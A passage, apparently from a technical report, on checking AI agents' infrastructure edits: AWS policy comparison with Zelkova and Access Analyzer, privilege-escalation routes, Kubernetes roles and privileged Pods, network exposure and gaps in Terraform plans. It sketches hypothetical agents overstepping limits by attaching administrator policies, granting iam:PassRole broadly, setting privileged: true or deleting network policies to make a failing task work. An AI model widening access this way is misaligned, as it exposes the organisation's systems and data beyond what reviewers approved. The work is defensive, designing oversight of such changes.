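Zelkova, the Amazon program that Backes and colleagues describe, answers these questions with an SMT solver. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. The solver searches for values that satisfy a formula, using built-in rules (the "theories") for text, numbers and other kinds of data, and it can also prove that no such values exist. Zelkova works in four steps:

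1. It turns each statement into a formula. The principal must be one of those listed, and so must the action and the resource, and every condition must hold.
2. It combines the statements. The policy allows a request if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does.
3. It asks the solver whether one policy allows anything that the other does not, and then asks the same question in reverse.
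4. It reports whether the first policy is less permissive, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable.

Zelkova translates wildcards and network address ranges into rules that a solver can reason about. The pattern `cs240/*` becomes the rule that the resource's name begins with `cs240/`. An address range becomes a rule about an address's first binary digits, so `11.22.33.0/24` fixes the first 24 and `11.22.0.0/16` fixes the first 16. The solver can then prove that every address in the first range is also in the second without listing them, which matters because there are far too many possible requests to test one at a time.

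A solver could take impractically long on some of these questions, but such cases seem rare. Zelkova answered 99% of one million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or if the policy contains something it can't translate. A team should send those changes to a person, since "unknown" doesn't mean the change is safe. The 2018 version gave only a verdict, but Backes and colleagues planned to add an example request.

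### Three checks that AWS offers

Customers can run checks of this kind through IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service for reviewing permissions. The three checks answer different questions, and each one returns PASS or FAIL:

| Check | What it examines | What PASS means |
|---|---|---|
| `CheckNoNewAccess` | An old policy and a new one | The new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't |
| `CheckAccessNotGranted` | One policy and a list of actions, resources or both | The policy allows none of the listed access |
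| `CheckNoPublicAccess` | One policy on a resource such as a bucket | The policy doesn't allow public access |

A FAIL is less certain than a PASS because, according to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, it means that the updated policy might allow new access. The result can include reasons that identify the statement responsible.

Here is what the three checks should return for four edits to the invoice policy, which lets Dana read invoices over an encrypted connection. `CheckAccessNotGranted` is set to look for permission to delete files:

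| Edit | `CheckNoNewAccess` | `CheckAccessNotGranted` | `CheckNoPublicAccess` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the deny statement | FAIL | PASS | PASS |
| Replace Dana's name with an asterisk | FAIL | PASS | FAIL |
| Let Dana delete invoices too | FAIL | FAIL | PASS |
| Delete only the deny statement's condition | PASS | PASS | PASS |

The last edit locks everyone out of the invoices but passes all three checks because none of them tests for lost access. A team could detect the lockout by running `CheckNoNewAccess` again with the old and new policies swapped. It would pay for the second run, since AWS charges for each check for new access, according to *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*.

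The old policy in `CheckNoNewAccess` doesn't have to be last week's version. It can be a reference policy that sets a limit on all future versions. AWS recommends starting with a statement that allows everything and then denying whatever the team wants to catch:

```
allow   every action         every resource
deny    s3:PutBucketPolicy   my-sensitive-bucket
```

If a reference policy allows everything except rewriting a sensitive bucket's access rules, a new policy can exceed it only by allowing that action. In AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, an automated job compares each pull request with a reference policy and posts any failure as a comment. The post also compares two versions of a policy directly. The old version lets people start and stop only the servers tagged with their own name. The new version omits the tag condition, so the check returns FAIL.

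Reference policies can cause false alarms if they are too broad. Suppose a team's reference policy denies every S3 action on the sensitive bucket. Some S3 actions, such as listing all the account's buckets, don't apply to any particular bucket, so a policy has to grant them on the resource `*`. AWS warns that the check doesn't account for this, so it treats the asterisk as including the sensitive bucket and fails a harmless policy. The check also has no information about which accounts belong to the customer's organisation, so it can't distinguish a newly named account inside the organisation from one outside it.

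`CheckAccessNotGranted` doesn't need a reference policy. According to AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted*, if the user lists both actions and resources, the check looks for permission to perform at least one of the actions on at least one of the resources. It examines only the new version, so it also fails an edit that leaves a forbidden permission unchanged. *The Duplicitous Nature of AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM)* (2025), a conference talk, compares blocking actions one by one to whack-a-mole, because an action missing from the team's list may remain open.

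`CheckNoPublicAccess` supports 26 resource types, including buckets, message queues and encryption keys. It returns an error for any other type, according to AWS's *CheckNoPublicAccess*. A review program must not count that error as a PASS. The check also doesn't detect access that is broad but not public, such as letting every employee read the payroll files.

All three checks need the policy's full text. If an agent's change creates a bucket and a policy that refers to it, parts of the policy may be unavailable until Terraform applies the change. The team then has to fill in realistic placeholders before running the check, or check the policy again after the apply.

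### What comparing two documents misses

An agent can widen access without editing any policy. Suppose a nightly reporting job runs under a role, which is an identity with its own permissions that people or programs can take on temporarily. The job fails because it lacks a permission, and the agent adds this to the Terraform code:

```hcl
resource "aws_iam_role_policy_attachment" "reports" {
  role       = aws_iam_role.reports.name
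  policy_arn = "arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/AdministratorAccess"
}
```

This change attaches AWS's ready-made administrator policy to the role, so the reporting job can now do almost anything in the account. `CheckNoNewAccess` compares two policy documents and doesn't check which policies are attached to which roles. Because the text of the administrator policy hasn't changed, a program that ran `CheckNoNewAccess` only on edited policies would miss the new access. Detaching a policy can also widen access if it contained a deny statement.

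When a role has several policies attached, a program can merge all the role's statements from before the change into one document and all those from after it into another, then compare the two. This works because AWS combines a role's own policies the same way it combines the statements within a single policy. The Terraform plan lists the attachments being added or removed, but the program may have to fetch existing attachments and the text of ready-made policies from AWS.

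Each role has a trust policy that names the principals who can assume it. `CheckNoNewAccess` accepts trust policies, so it can detect that an agent has added a contractor's account to the list. But it returns the same FAIL whether the role can read one log file or administer the company's entire cloud environment, so a reviewer also needs to know what the role can do.

### Several policies at once

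Merging does not work when policies belong to different things, such as a role and a bucket. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show why with an example. A role called Ace, in account 111, wants to read a bucket called Photo, which belongs to account 222. Because the request crosses accounts, both sides have to permit it:

| Case | Photo's policy | Ace's policy | AWS's decision |
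|---|---|---|---|
| A | Allows account 111 | None | Refuse |
| B | None | Allows reading Photo | Refuse |
| C | Allows account 111 | Allows reading Photo | Allow |

In case C, the bucket's owner trusts account 111 as a whole, and that account's administrator passes the permission on to Ace. The bucket's policy never mentions Ace. If a program uses Zelkova to check separately whether each policy allows Ace's request, the result in both B and C is no for the bucket's policy and yes for Ace's own. But AWS refuses the request in B and allows it in C, so no rule for combining the two results can be right in both cases.

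An agent can turn case B into case C with a one-line edit. If it adds account 111 to the bucket's policy, `CheckNoNewAccess` should report that the policy now allows a new account. The check won't report that Ace can read the photographs, because that also depends on a policy in someone else's account.

Barnett and colleagues at AWS built a model that handles these combinations. It uses Zelkova for each policy but can check more than one principal. For the Photo bucket, it checks whether the policy allows Ace directly and whether the policy allows account 111, which could pass the permission on. It then combines these checks in the same order as AWS's own program and gives the resulting formula to a solver. The model also covers policies that limit permissions across an organisation.

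The researchers tested the model on about 1,500 generated combinations of policies and requests, and its answers matched those of the real AWS program every time. The tests also found two unusual cases missing from AWS's public documentation, which AWS has since corrected. The test cases varied whether each policy allowed or denied the request, but not how the policies were written, so the result depends on Zelkova analyzing single policies correctly.

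Amazon uses the model internally for about two million requests a week. One tool lists everyone who can reach certain sensitive data. Another checks that proposed changes to organisation-wide limits neither permit forbidden access nor remove permissions that applications need. That check is close to what a reviewer of an agent's change would want. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues described tools for AWS's customers as a next step.

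Jones, a consultant at the security company WithSecure, has presented IAMSpy, a tool that uses a solver to determine from an account's whole IAM configuration whether a given user or role can perform an action.

### How one permission can lead to others

Even a complete list of what a role can do directly may understate its power, because some permissions can be used to gain others. For example, a role might edit its own policies, create login credentials for another user, or assume a more powerful role. It might also assign a powerful role to a program it controls and then act through that program.

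In AWS, the `iam:PassRole` permission lets an engineer or agent assign a role to a service. Someone creating a web server often needs this permission, because the server needs a role to read its settings from storage. The permission is dangerous when it covers every role in the account. AWS warns that a developer could then pass on a privileged role, intentionally or not, and so increase somebody's privileges.

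Suppose a deployment fails because the agent's role isn't allowed to assign a role to a server, and the agent fixes this by adding `iam:PassRole` on all resources. `CheckNoNewAccess` would return FAIL, but it would also return FAIL for permission to read one more log file. A reviewer who saw only one new action in the result could easily underestimate the change.

A more thorough check would work out everything the role could eventually reach:

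1. List the requests that the role can make directly.
2. Look for permissions that lead to other identities or let the role change policies, and add whatever access it could gain through them.
3. Repeat the second step with the enlarged list until it stops growing.
4. Do the same for the policies as they were before the change, and compare the two lists.

This check needs information about every role in the account, and it will sometimes include routes that wouldn't work in practice. A simpler option is to list sensitive roles in a reference policy, as AWS does in its example. Any new policy that allows someone to pass one of those roles then fails the check.

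### Counting the new requests

A verdict of "wider" doesn't distinguish a small change from an enormous one. Eiers and colleagues wrote Quacky, a tool that counts the solutions to `new AND NOT old` instead of only checking whether one exists. For the simplified Capital One policy, they assumed that a resource name has at most 20 characters, chosen from 66 possibilities, which gives about 2.5 × 10³⁶ possible names. The policy with an asterisk allows reading about that many more resources than the one limited to the `firewall` bucket, which allows about 10²⁰ more than a policy that names two individual files.

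The count includes every possible name, whether or not a file with that name exists, so a company with 50 buckets can expose at most 50, however high the count. If the company knows its real resources or users, it can add them to the formula, and Quacky will count only those. Counting is most useful when the correct number is small. In one forum policy, a wildcard in a list of user identifiers allowed 8.39 × 10¹⁰ identifiers. Without the wildcard, the count was two, which is easy to compare with the two users the owner had in mind.

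A policy that limits access to a list of network addresses restricts little if the list covers a large part of the internet. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) presents ways to count the addresses a policy allows, for use in an AWS safeguard called Block Public Access.

A count doesn't measure harm, however, as a mistake by AWS shows. In December 2021 it expanded the policy used by its automated customer-support systems. AWS meant to give them access only to information about customers' storage, but it accidentally included `s3:GetObject`, which reads the files themselves. A bot that tracks changes to AWS's policies published the edit, people raised concerns, and AWS removed the permission. Eiers and colleagues counted the requests that simplified versions of the policy allowed:

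| Version | Actions | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| With the mistake | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| After the correction | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

The 22 extra actions that AWS kept multiplied the number of allowed requests by about 4 × 10⁶⁶, while the mistaken one raised it by a quarter. (The paper calls the smaller increase "almost an order of magnitude", but its figures give a factor of 1.25.) A team that ranked changes by the number of new requests would have largely ignored the one that exposed customers' files. The count depends on how many names an action could apply to, not on whether the action reads a file or only its settings. A change that allows just one new request can be the worst of all if that request deletes the only backup.

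A check on an agent's work is probably more useful if it shows a few of the newly allowed requests instead of counting them. A reviewer can judge "The reporting job could delete the orders backup" more easily than a 206-digit count.

### Is a proof necessary?

Most policy edits are simple, and a solver may seem excessive for them. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* (2022), a conference talk whose speaker had built a simplified version of Zelkova from the published paper, argued that its formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". If an agent adds one action to a list, a person can see the new permission, and a short program can compare the old and new lists. Backes and colleagues' own data give this view some support. Amazon built a special solver for complicated wildcard patterns, but it was the fastest solver in only 525 of two million randomly selected checks.

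The talk's abstract also notes that a proof is only as good as the specification it is based on. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, a paper on summarising what policies allow, raises the same difficulty: users ultimately want to know whether their policy is correct, but a solver can't check that until somebody defines "correct". For example, a proof that a policy isn't public is of little use if the danger is a contractor with too much access.

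Comparing a policy with its previous version avoids part of this difficulty because the old policy serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. Edits that a simple program gets wrong, such as a deleted deny statement or a changed condition operator, also tend to look harmless, so a reviewer can't easily pick them out for closer study. When a check usually takes a fraction of a second, it makes sense to run it on every policy change. To save reviewers' time, AWS recommends automatically approving policies that pass and examining the rest.

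Some claims are also hard to support without a proof. Stedi, a company whose software stores data for its customers, wanted assurance that none of its own accounts or staff could ever read that data. Even if AWS refused a thousand test requests, some other request might succeed. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023) describe the solver-based system they built to provide that assurance in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*.

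The objection is therefore a good reason not to require elaborate specifications for routine edits, but a weak reason to skip an automatic comparison. A change that fails the comparison may still be legitimate, so someone has to decide whether the task needed the new access.

### When the old policy is already too broad

A PASS from `CheckNoNewAccess` means only that access hasn't grown. If the old policy already allows every action on every resource, no edit can widen it, so the check will always pass.

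Policies that allow far too much are common. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, studied 789 open-source applications made of serverless functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. Their tool, PrivLess, finds the AWS operations an application's code uses and compares the permissions they require with those its policy grants. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. The averages were 683 and 2.4, with most of the gap due to a minority of policies with wildcards. Applications with a wildcard in their lists of actions had 2,878 permissions on average, while the others had about 15.

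Overall, 376 of the applications (47.7%) had more permissions than PrivLess found necessary. Ten allowed every action in AWS, and seven of these also allowed them on every resource. Permissions that could help their holder gain further privileges appeared in 93 applications, but only 19 needed them. (The paper gives the 93 as 18.8% of applications, but 93 out of 789 is 11.8%.)

One of the applications manages a list of tasks. Its five functions share a policy with six permissions, although each function needs only one. The function that displays the list can therefore also delete tasks. Suppose an agent adds faulty third-party code to that function, and an attacker uses the flaw to take control of the function. The attacker could then erase the whole list. The agent's pull request wouldn't change the policy, so a check for new access would find nothing wrong.

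PrivLess can miss permissions that a program needs, such as when it contacts AWS through another company's library. When the researchers tested the reduced policies on 31 functions, one stopped working because the analysis had missed a permission. The sample came from public projects built with one deployment tool, and a company's private policies may be better or worse.

A reference policy offers some protection because it sets a fixed limit, whatever the old policy allowed. The team can also narrow the old policy first. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* describes a tool that takes less than a minute per role to propose a smaller policy from records of what the role has done. However, the records may not include rare but necessary operations, such as restoring a backup. Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *IAM Policy Autopilot*, instead generate a policy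 from the application's code, which could give an agent a better starting point than a wildcard. With either method, the team can then use the narrower policy as the "old" one in later comparisons.

### Azure and Google Cloud

The same definition of widening applies outside AWS. Microsoft's Azure grants access through roles, which list permitted actions, and role assignments, which give someone a role over a certain scope, such as one storage account or a whole subscription. An agent can therefore widen access by enlarging an assignment's scope, without editing the role. Eiers and colleagues translated these rules into formulas and ran Quacky on five of Azure's built-in roles. The administrator login role for virtual machines, for example, allowed twice as many requests as the ordinary user login role.

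Yeboah-Duako and Datta list Azure Monitor and Google's Security Command Center as tools for checking permissions after deployment. They limited their study to AWS because Azure and Google Cloud applications usually get their permissions through role assignments made outside the application's repository. A diff of the application's code wouldn't show those assignments. If the team manages them in Terraform, they should appear in the Terraform plan, where a reviewer can check who receives which role and over what scope.

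## What should be flagged in Kubernetes manifests and network rules?

Kubernetes has no exact equivalent of a Terraform plan. When someone applies a manifest, the cluster's API server stores the new object, and controllers then act on it. A reviewer can preview the stored object, but not the full list of Pods, disks and load balancers that the controllers would create or delete.

### Three partial previews

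The simplest way to preview a change is to render the manifests. Many teams generate their manifests with Helm, which fills in templates from a file of values, or Kustomize, which applies edits to a shared set of files. The commands `helm template` and `kubectl kustomize` print the finished objects. A reviewer can compare the output from before and after an agent's edit to see which objects changed, since one changed word in a values file may alter 20 of them.

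A server-side dry run, `kubectl apply --dry-run=server`, goes further by having the API server handle the request as if it were real without storing anything. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for this feature, explains that the server merges the change into the existing object, runs its usual checks and returns the result. It does the same for deletions. The `--dry-run=client` option skips the server, so it performs none of these steps.

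The third preview, `kubectl diff`, compares the live object with the one the change would produce. Kubernetes' *kubectl diff* lists the exit codes as 0 for no differences, 1 for differences, and anything higher for an error. An automated check must not treat an error as a clean result.

| Preview | What it includes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered manifests | Every object that the templates produce | The live cluster and anything the server would add or refuse |
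| Server-side dry run | The final object, with default values filled in | Later actions by controllers |
| `kubectl diff` | Differences from the live object | Later actions by controllers, and automatic deletions unless the user adds `--prune` |

*Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, from the Knative project for running web services on Kubernetes, says that a dry run starts no Pods and contacts no outside systems. A manifest with a misspelled image name can therefore pass.

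A server-side dry run requires permission to make the real change, so an agent that can preview its own edit this way can usually apply it too. A team can avoid this by having a separate job run the preview and post the result on the pull request.

### Roles that lead to more access

A Kubernetes role lists permitted actions, such as reading Secrets, which hold passwords and keys. A Role applies within one namespace, a named section of the cluster, while a ClusterRole can apply across the whole cluster. A binding gives a role to a person or to a service account, the identity a program in a Pod uses.

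Unlike AWS policies, these roles have no deny statements, so removing a rule can't widen access. A check can concentrate on added rules, new bindings and Pods that switch to a different service account. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* describes several permissions that deserve a flag because they lead to others:

- `escalate` lets its holder create roles with more rights than the holder has, which Kubernetes normally prevents.
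- `bind` lets its holder assign roles containing rights that the holder lacks.
- `impersonate` lets its holder act as another user.
- Access to `nodes/proxy` lets its holder run commands in every Pod on a machine, without leaving the usual audit record.

Reviewers should also flag permission to read Secrets, because a Secret may hold the credentials of a more powerful account. They should flag permission to create Pods too, because roles control who may create a Pod but not what goes into it (Learnk8s, 2023). Someone who can create Pods can usually write one that loads the namespace's Secrets or runs under a more powerful service account there.

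A check that reads each object separately can miss these routes. Red Hat (2026) describes a Deployment whose service account has a cluster-wide binding to a role that can edit Secrets, roles and bindings. The scanner kube-linter warned only about the Secrets. kube-chainsaw, which links each program to its service account, binding and role, also flagged the power to change roles. The program can read and change every Secret in the cluster. Red Hat's post claims that it could make itself a cluster administrator with one command, but Kubernetes would refuse the new binding unless the program also had `bind` or already held an administrator's rights.

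### Pods that reach the machine

Containers on the same machine share its operating system, which normally keeps them apart. The setting `privileged: true` removes most of that separation, so an attacker who takes over a program in the container could also take over the machine and the other Pods on it. *KubeCap* (2026), a paper on reducing container permissions, cites earlier research in which a single privileged container was enough to compromise a whole cluster.

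A `hostPath` mount gives a container access to a folder on the host machine's disk, and the harm depends on the folder. A logging program may need to read the machine's logs, but a writable mount of the whole disk lets a program alter the machine.

The Kubernetes Pod Security Standards define three levels of rules for Pods. Privileged allows everything, Baseline blocks the most dangerous settings (including privileged containers and `hostPath` mounts), and Restricted also requires programs to run without administrator rights. A label on the namespace sets the level that the cluster enforces. If an agent changes the label from `restricted` to `privileged`, running Pods stay the same, but a later edit can add any setting that the stricter levels block. A check should therefore flag the label change, just as it should flag an edit that turns off a database's deletion protection.

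Flagging every scanner warning would be impractical. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) reports that three scanners found 14,375 distinct problems in 10,000 public manifests, and that only 1.54% of the problems were high severity. A check that compares the warnings before and after an edit and reports only the new ones would be much easier to use.

### A web server that won't start

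Suppose a shop's website runs on nginx, a common web server, and its manifest drops all Linux capabilities, the separate powers that make up an administrator's rights. The Pod keeps crashing because nginx tries to change the owner of its cache folder, which requires the `CHOWN` capability. Someone asks an agent to get the site running, and the agent makes this edit:

```diff
       containers:
         - name: web
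           image: nginx:latest
           securityContext:
-            capabilities:
-              drop: ["ALL"]
+            privileged: true
```

The site now starts, but the edit gives nginx nearly complete control of the machine when it only needed to change the owner of a folder. Since the site accepts public requests, an attacker who exploits a flaw in nginx could gain the same control.

A narrower fix keeps the restriction and uses a version of nginx built to run without administrator rights. That version listens on port 8080, so the Service, the object that directs traffic to the Pods, has to change as well:

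```diff
 # Deployment
-          image: nginx:latest
+          image: nginxinc/nginx-unprivileged:stable-alpine
           ports:
-            - containerPort: 80
+            - containerPort: 8080
 # Service
-      targetPort: 80
+      targetPort: 8080
```

If the team has to keep the original image, the agent could restore `CHOWN` and any other capability that nginx turns out to need.

A dry run would probably accept both edits, and it would also have accepted the manifest that crashed. The agent needs a test cluster to find out whether the narrower fix works. Without one, `privileged: true` is tempting because it removes almost any permission problem at once.

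### How secure are the manifests that models write?

The crash in this example comes from Dearbhadh's *Manifest Test Assessment* (2026), in which a project on language models and Kubernetes security asked 16 models to write a Deployment and a Service for nginx. Each model answered three versions of the request, and the project tested the manifests on a small local cluster.

| Request | Manifests that worked | Manifests rated Restricted |
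|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 14 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| "Suitable for production" | 8 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| "Secured and hardened" | 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

The models usually left out security settings unless the request called for them. When they added restrictions, they often broke nginx. Nine of the 13 failed manifests failed because a restriction stopped the server from starting. In the hardened group, 11 manifests both worked and received the Restricted rating.

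These figures are rough. According to Dearbhadh's *Methodology*, each model had a single attempt, and Claude Code did the scoring. Claude Code scored inconsistently, denying one model the Restricted rating for adding a capability that the standard permits but giving the rating to other answers with the same addition. The newest model tested dates from May 2026.

Two other studies tested how well models repair manifests, and their results appear to conflict. Ghorab and colleagues gave six models the 10,000 public manifests, with a description of each problem, and used a program to correct errors in the files' structure. GPT-5.4 fixed 98.6% of the problems and introduced 79 new ones. Without the program, it fixed 90.6%. The paper's counts of new problems in its earlier experiments are less reliable, because five of the six models have identical counts in two different experiments.

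Shaikh (2026), in *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?*, tested four models on a purpose-built hospital system with 36 Deployments. In 25 of its 31 security problems, a correct repair usually depended on a fact about the running cluster, such as which programs call each other. Given only the scanner's warning and the current manifest, the models produced a correct repair in 11 of 99 trials. With information from the live cluster, they succeeded in 78 of 100.

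Ghorab and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the file was valid and the scanners no longer reported problems. Shaikh also required the repair to preserve the connections and access that the program needed. Most of the failed repairs would have satisfied the scanner but not this requirement. For example, a model might block all of a program's outgoing traffic, including its calls to the payment service. For network rules, the models scored 0 out of 20 without the cluster information and 19 out of 20 with it. Shaikh's scoring required one exact value in each repair, so it may have rejected some that would have worked.

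*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of risks in AI-written software, notes that researchers usually test models on repairing configurations written by people rather than writing new ones. The three studies above also asked for single answers, so they don't show how an agent would behave if it could run the manifest, read the error and try again.

### Deletions that spread

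Deleting a namespace deletes everything in it. A dry run of that deletion returns only the namespace, because a controller removes the contents later. A check therefore has to list the contents itself and look for stored data.

A program in a cluster requests a disk through an object called a PersistentVolumeClaim. Another object, the PersistentVolume, represents the disk, and its reclaim policy determines what happens to the disk when someone deletes the claim. With `Retain`, the disk remains and an administrator can reconnect it. `Delete`, the default for disks that Kubernetes creates automatically, removes the disk along with the claim. A check should flag the deletion of any claim and any change from `Retain` to `Delete`.

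Flux, which both HelixML and blendedlabs used, can also delete objects that disappear from the repository. This is called pruning, and a small edit can trigger it. Suppose an agent tidies up a name in the shop's Kustomize file:

```diff
-namespace: shop-prod
+namespace: shop
```

An object's namespace is part of its identity, so Flux treats everything in the shop as new. It creates a second copy in `shop` and prunes the originals in `shop-prod`, including the claim for the orders disk. If the reclaim policy is `Delete`, the orders are lost and the new shop starts with an empty disk. Renaming a database in Terraform without a `moved` block has a similar result.

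`kubectl diff` would show many new objects here and no deletions. With `--prune`, it also lists deletions, but `kubectl` and Flux choose what to prune by different rules, so their lists may not match. Reviewers can check more dependably by rendering both versions of the repository and looking for objects that appear only in the old one.

For objects that manage others, like the block removed at blendedlabs, that comparison should also include a list of everything they manage.

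### What outsiders can reach

A Service's type determines who can connect to it. The default, `ClusterIP`, gives it an address inside the cluster. `NodePort` opens a port on every machine in the cluster, and `LoadBalancer` requests a load balancer from the cloud provider, which usually has a public address. Changing `ClusterIP` to `LoadBalancer` is a one-word edit that can expose an internal program to the internet.

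Models often choose a public service type. In Dearbhadh's basic test, eight of the 15 usable answers specified a `LoadBalancer`, five a `ClusterIP` and two a `NodePort`. The request was for a service "exposing the application", so a public address was a reasonable interpretation. An agent working on an internal dashboard would need to choose a type without a public address.

Deleting a Kubernetes network policy, which controls traffic to and from Pods, can widen access. A Pod with no network policy accepts connections from anywhere that can reach it, but once a policy applies, the Pod accepts only what its policies allow. Deleting the only policy on incoming traffic therefore opens the Pod completely, while deleting one of several can block traffic the Pod needs. Policies select Pods by label, so an agent can also remove a Pod's protection by changing the Pod's label without editing the policy.

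In cloud firewalls, the range `0.0.0.0/0` means every IPv4 address, and `::/0` means every IPv6 address. A text search for these two ranges is useful, but it misses combinations such as `0.0.0.0/1` and `128.0.0.0/1`, which together cover every IPv4 address. The check should calculate which addresses the rules allow, then look at the port, because a public website needs to accept connections from everyone but a database almost never does.

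No single object determines whether an outsider can reach a program. Suppose the shop has a sales dashboard without a login page. It has a public load balancer, but the cloud firewall admits only the office's addresses, and a network policy accepts connections only from other Pods in its namespace. Two agents then make separate edits:

| Situation | Cloud firewall | Network policy | Can the public reach the dashboard? |
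|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edits | Office only | Other Pods only | No |
| First agent deletes the policy | Office only | None | No |
| Second agent opens the firewall | Every address | None | Yes |

A check for public access would pass the first edit, and a reviewer of the second might assume that the network policy still exists. To catch the problem, a program has to combine the load balancer, firewall and network policies to work out who can reach each Pod before and after the edit, then report any new connection. The firewall rules may be in a Terraform repository and the network policies in another, so the program needs to read both. It also needs the live settings, because some cloud providers open the firewall automatically when someone creates a load balancer.

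An attacker can also move from one program to the next. In Shaikh's hospital system, one working attack went from the public entrance through six connections to an archive of insurance claims. Shaikh notes that a minor fault in a public program and a serious one in an internal program can together create an attack route that neither fault's warning would show on its own.

Shaikh's tool builds its map from calls that programs made during a recent period, five minutes by default, so it can miss a monthly billing job. It also doesn't show connections that the rules permit but no program has used. A check on exposure should start from what the rules permit. Recorded calls are more useful for finding out whether a stricter rule would break something.

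### Checking again when the cluster receives the change

Admission control is a set of checks that the API server runs on each request to create, change or delete an object, after confirming that the sender has permission and before storing anything. Kubernetes has a built-in check for the Pod Security levels, and teams can add their own rules through a policy-as-code engine.

Admission checks also cover changes that never go through a pull request, such as the deletion of HelixML's CI system. A rule that blocked the deletion of anything labelled as production might have stopped it, if the CI system had that label. Admission checks also apply to Pods that controllers create, and they can examine the finished object with the server's defaults filled in.

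If the web server's namespace enforces the Restricted level, the API server still accepts the Deployment with `privileged: true`, because the built-in check blocks only Pods. It then refuses each new Pod that a controller tries to create from the Deployment. The machine stays safe, but the team may think the change succeeded until somebody notices that the new Pods are missing. A second namespace label makes the API server return a warning when it receives the Deployment, even in a dry run, so a reviewer can see the warning before merging.

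Admission control also has gaps. A rule usually examines one request at a time, so it could easily accept both edits to the sales dashboard. Admission control doesn't recheck objects already in the cluster, and commands sent through `nodes/proxy` bypass it. An agent with permission to edit namespace labels or the rules could switch off the protection. The agent's role should not include those permissions.

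The cluster also has no record of the reason for a change, which a reviewer can find in the pull request. It therefore makes sense to run the same rules on the pull request and in the cluster. The author then gets an early explanation, and the cluster still rejects a dangerous object if someone skips the review.

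## What can a clean plan or a passed scan miss?

A Terraform plan predicts changes to the resources Terraform manages, and a scan searches for patterns covered by existing rules. A change can look harmless in both and still delete data, cause an outage or run an attacker's program. Applying a saved plan file removes some of these risks, but most remain.

### Values that don't exist yet

Suppose an agent creates an encryption key and a policy that lets the reporting job use it. The policy includes the key's identifier, which AWS doesn't assign until it creates the key. If the code builds the policy as a single JSON string, Terraform marks the whole string as unknown until the apply. If the agent also added a statement to the policy that lets the job delete files from every storage bucket, the plan won't show it.

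A reviewer can still find the extra statement in the diff. A program that checks the plan should treat an unknown policy as a failure, because it has no policy text to examine. The team can also split the change in two, so that the first apply creates the key and the second plan contains the policy's full text.

### Scripts and functions that run during the apply

A plan doesn't show what a provisioner script will do. Here an agent adds a server for reports and a script that loads test data:

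```hcl
resource "aws_instance" "reports" {
  ami           = var.image
  instance_type = "t3.small"

  provisioner "local-exec" {
    command = "./load-test-data.sh"
  }
}
```

Applying a Terraform plan with totals of 1 to add, 0 to change and 0 to destroy can still delete data if the apply runs a script. A script that fills a table might empty it first. If the machine running Terraform has the password to the production database, the apply could delete every order. The reviewer has to read the script itself, which may be in another repository.

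Terraform can also plan an "action". In an example from HashiCorp, the action calls a function on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand. The plan identifies the function, but the reviewer has to read the function's code to find out what it will do.

### Plans made from incorrect records

An incorrect state can make the whole plan misleading, as at DataTalks.Club, where Terraform planned to build a platform that already existed.

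Missing permissions can have a similar effect. HashiCorp's *Running a Terraform code on HCP Terraform Enterprise that manages tfe provider* describes plans that propose to create resources already in the state. This happens when the provider, which manages HashiCorp's own hosted service, isn't logged in properly or lacks permission to read the existing resources. Other providers may stop with an error, which is safer. A team that gives an agent narrow credentials for planning should check that those credentials cover everything the plan has to read.

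The options an agent chooses can also make a plan less reliable. Planning a large system can take several minutes, and `-refresh=false` speeds it up by skipping the check of the real resources. HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect. If someone had deleted a firewall group by hand, for example, the plan could report no changes. The `-target` option limits the plan to chosen resources and whatever they depend on, so drift elsewhere can go unnoticed. Reviewers therefore need to see the command as well as its output.

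Even a full plan may not show every change made outside Terraform. According to IBM, newer versions of Terraform report these changes only if they relate directly to something Terraform proposes to modify. If a colleague changes a setting that the code leaves unspecified, Terraform may have nothing to propose, and the reviewer may not learn of the change.

### What can change before the apply

An unsaved Terraform plan is just a preview, but when Terraform applies a saved plan file, it makes only the changes listed in that plan. The file contains the full Terraform code and its input variable values, so later edits to either don't affect it.

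Terraform also will not apply a saved plan if the state has changed since the plan was made. A thread on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that Terraform copies the state's lineage and serial into the plan file. The lineage is an identifier, and the serial is a number that goes up whenever Terraform saves a new version of the state. Before applying the plan, Terraform compares both with the latest state. If the serial differs, it stops with the error "Saved plan is stale". One user in the thread found that applying a plan with no changes left both values unchanged.

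This protection covers only changes that reach the state. Suppose a plan saved on Monday deletes a test database that a script can refill. On Tuesday a colleague loads real customer orders into it. Adding rows to a database doesn't alter Terraform's state, so the plan still matches the state on Wednesday, and applying it deletes the orders. Approvals should therefore expire quickly, and any check for data or backups should run again just before the apply.

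The plan file also omits the contents of scripts stored outside the Terraform code. It would contain the command that runs `load-test-data.sh`, but someone could change the script after a reviewer approved the plan. The team should save the approved version of the script with the plan.

When a plan goes stale, somebody has to review a new one. Terraform can't directly compare two plans, but a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests printing both as text and comparing the text, so the reviewer can concentrate on the differences. An automated job that responds to the stale-plan error by making a new plan and immediately applying it would apply a plan nobody had reviewed.

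### Things the provider doesn't predict

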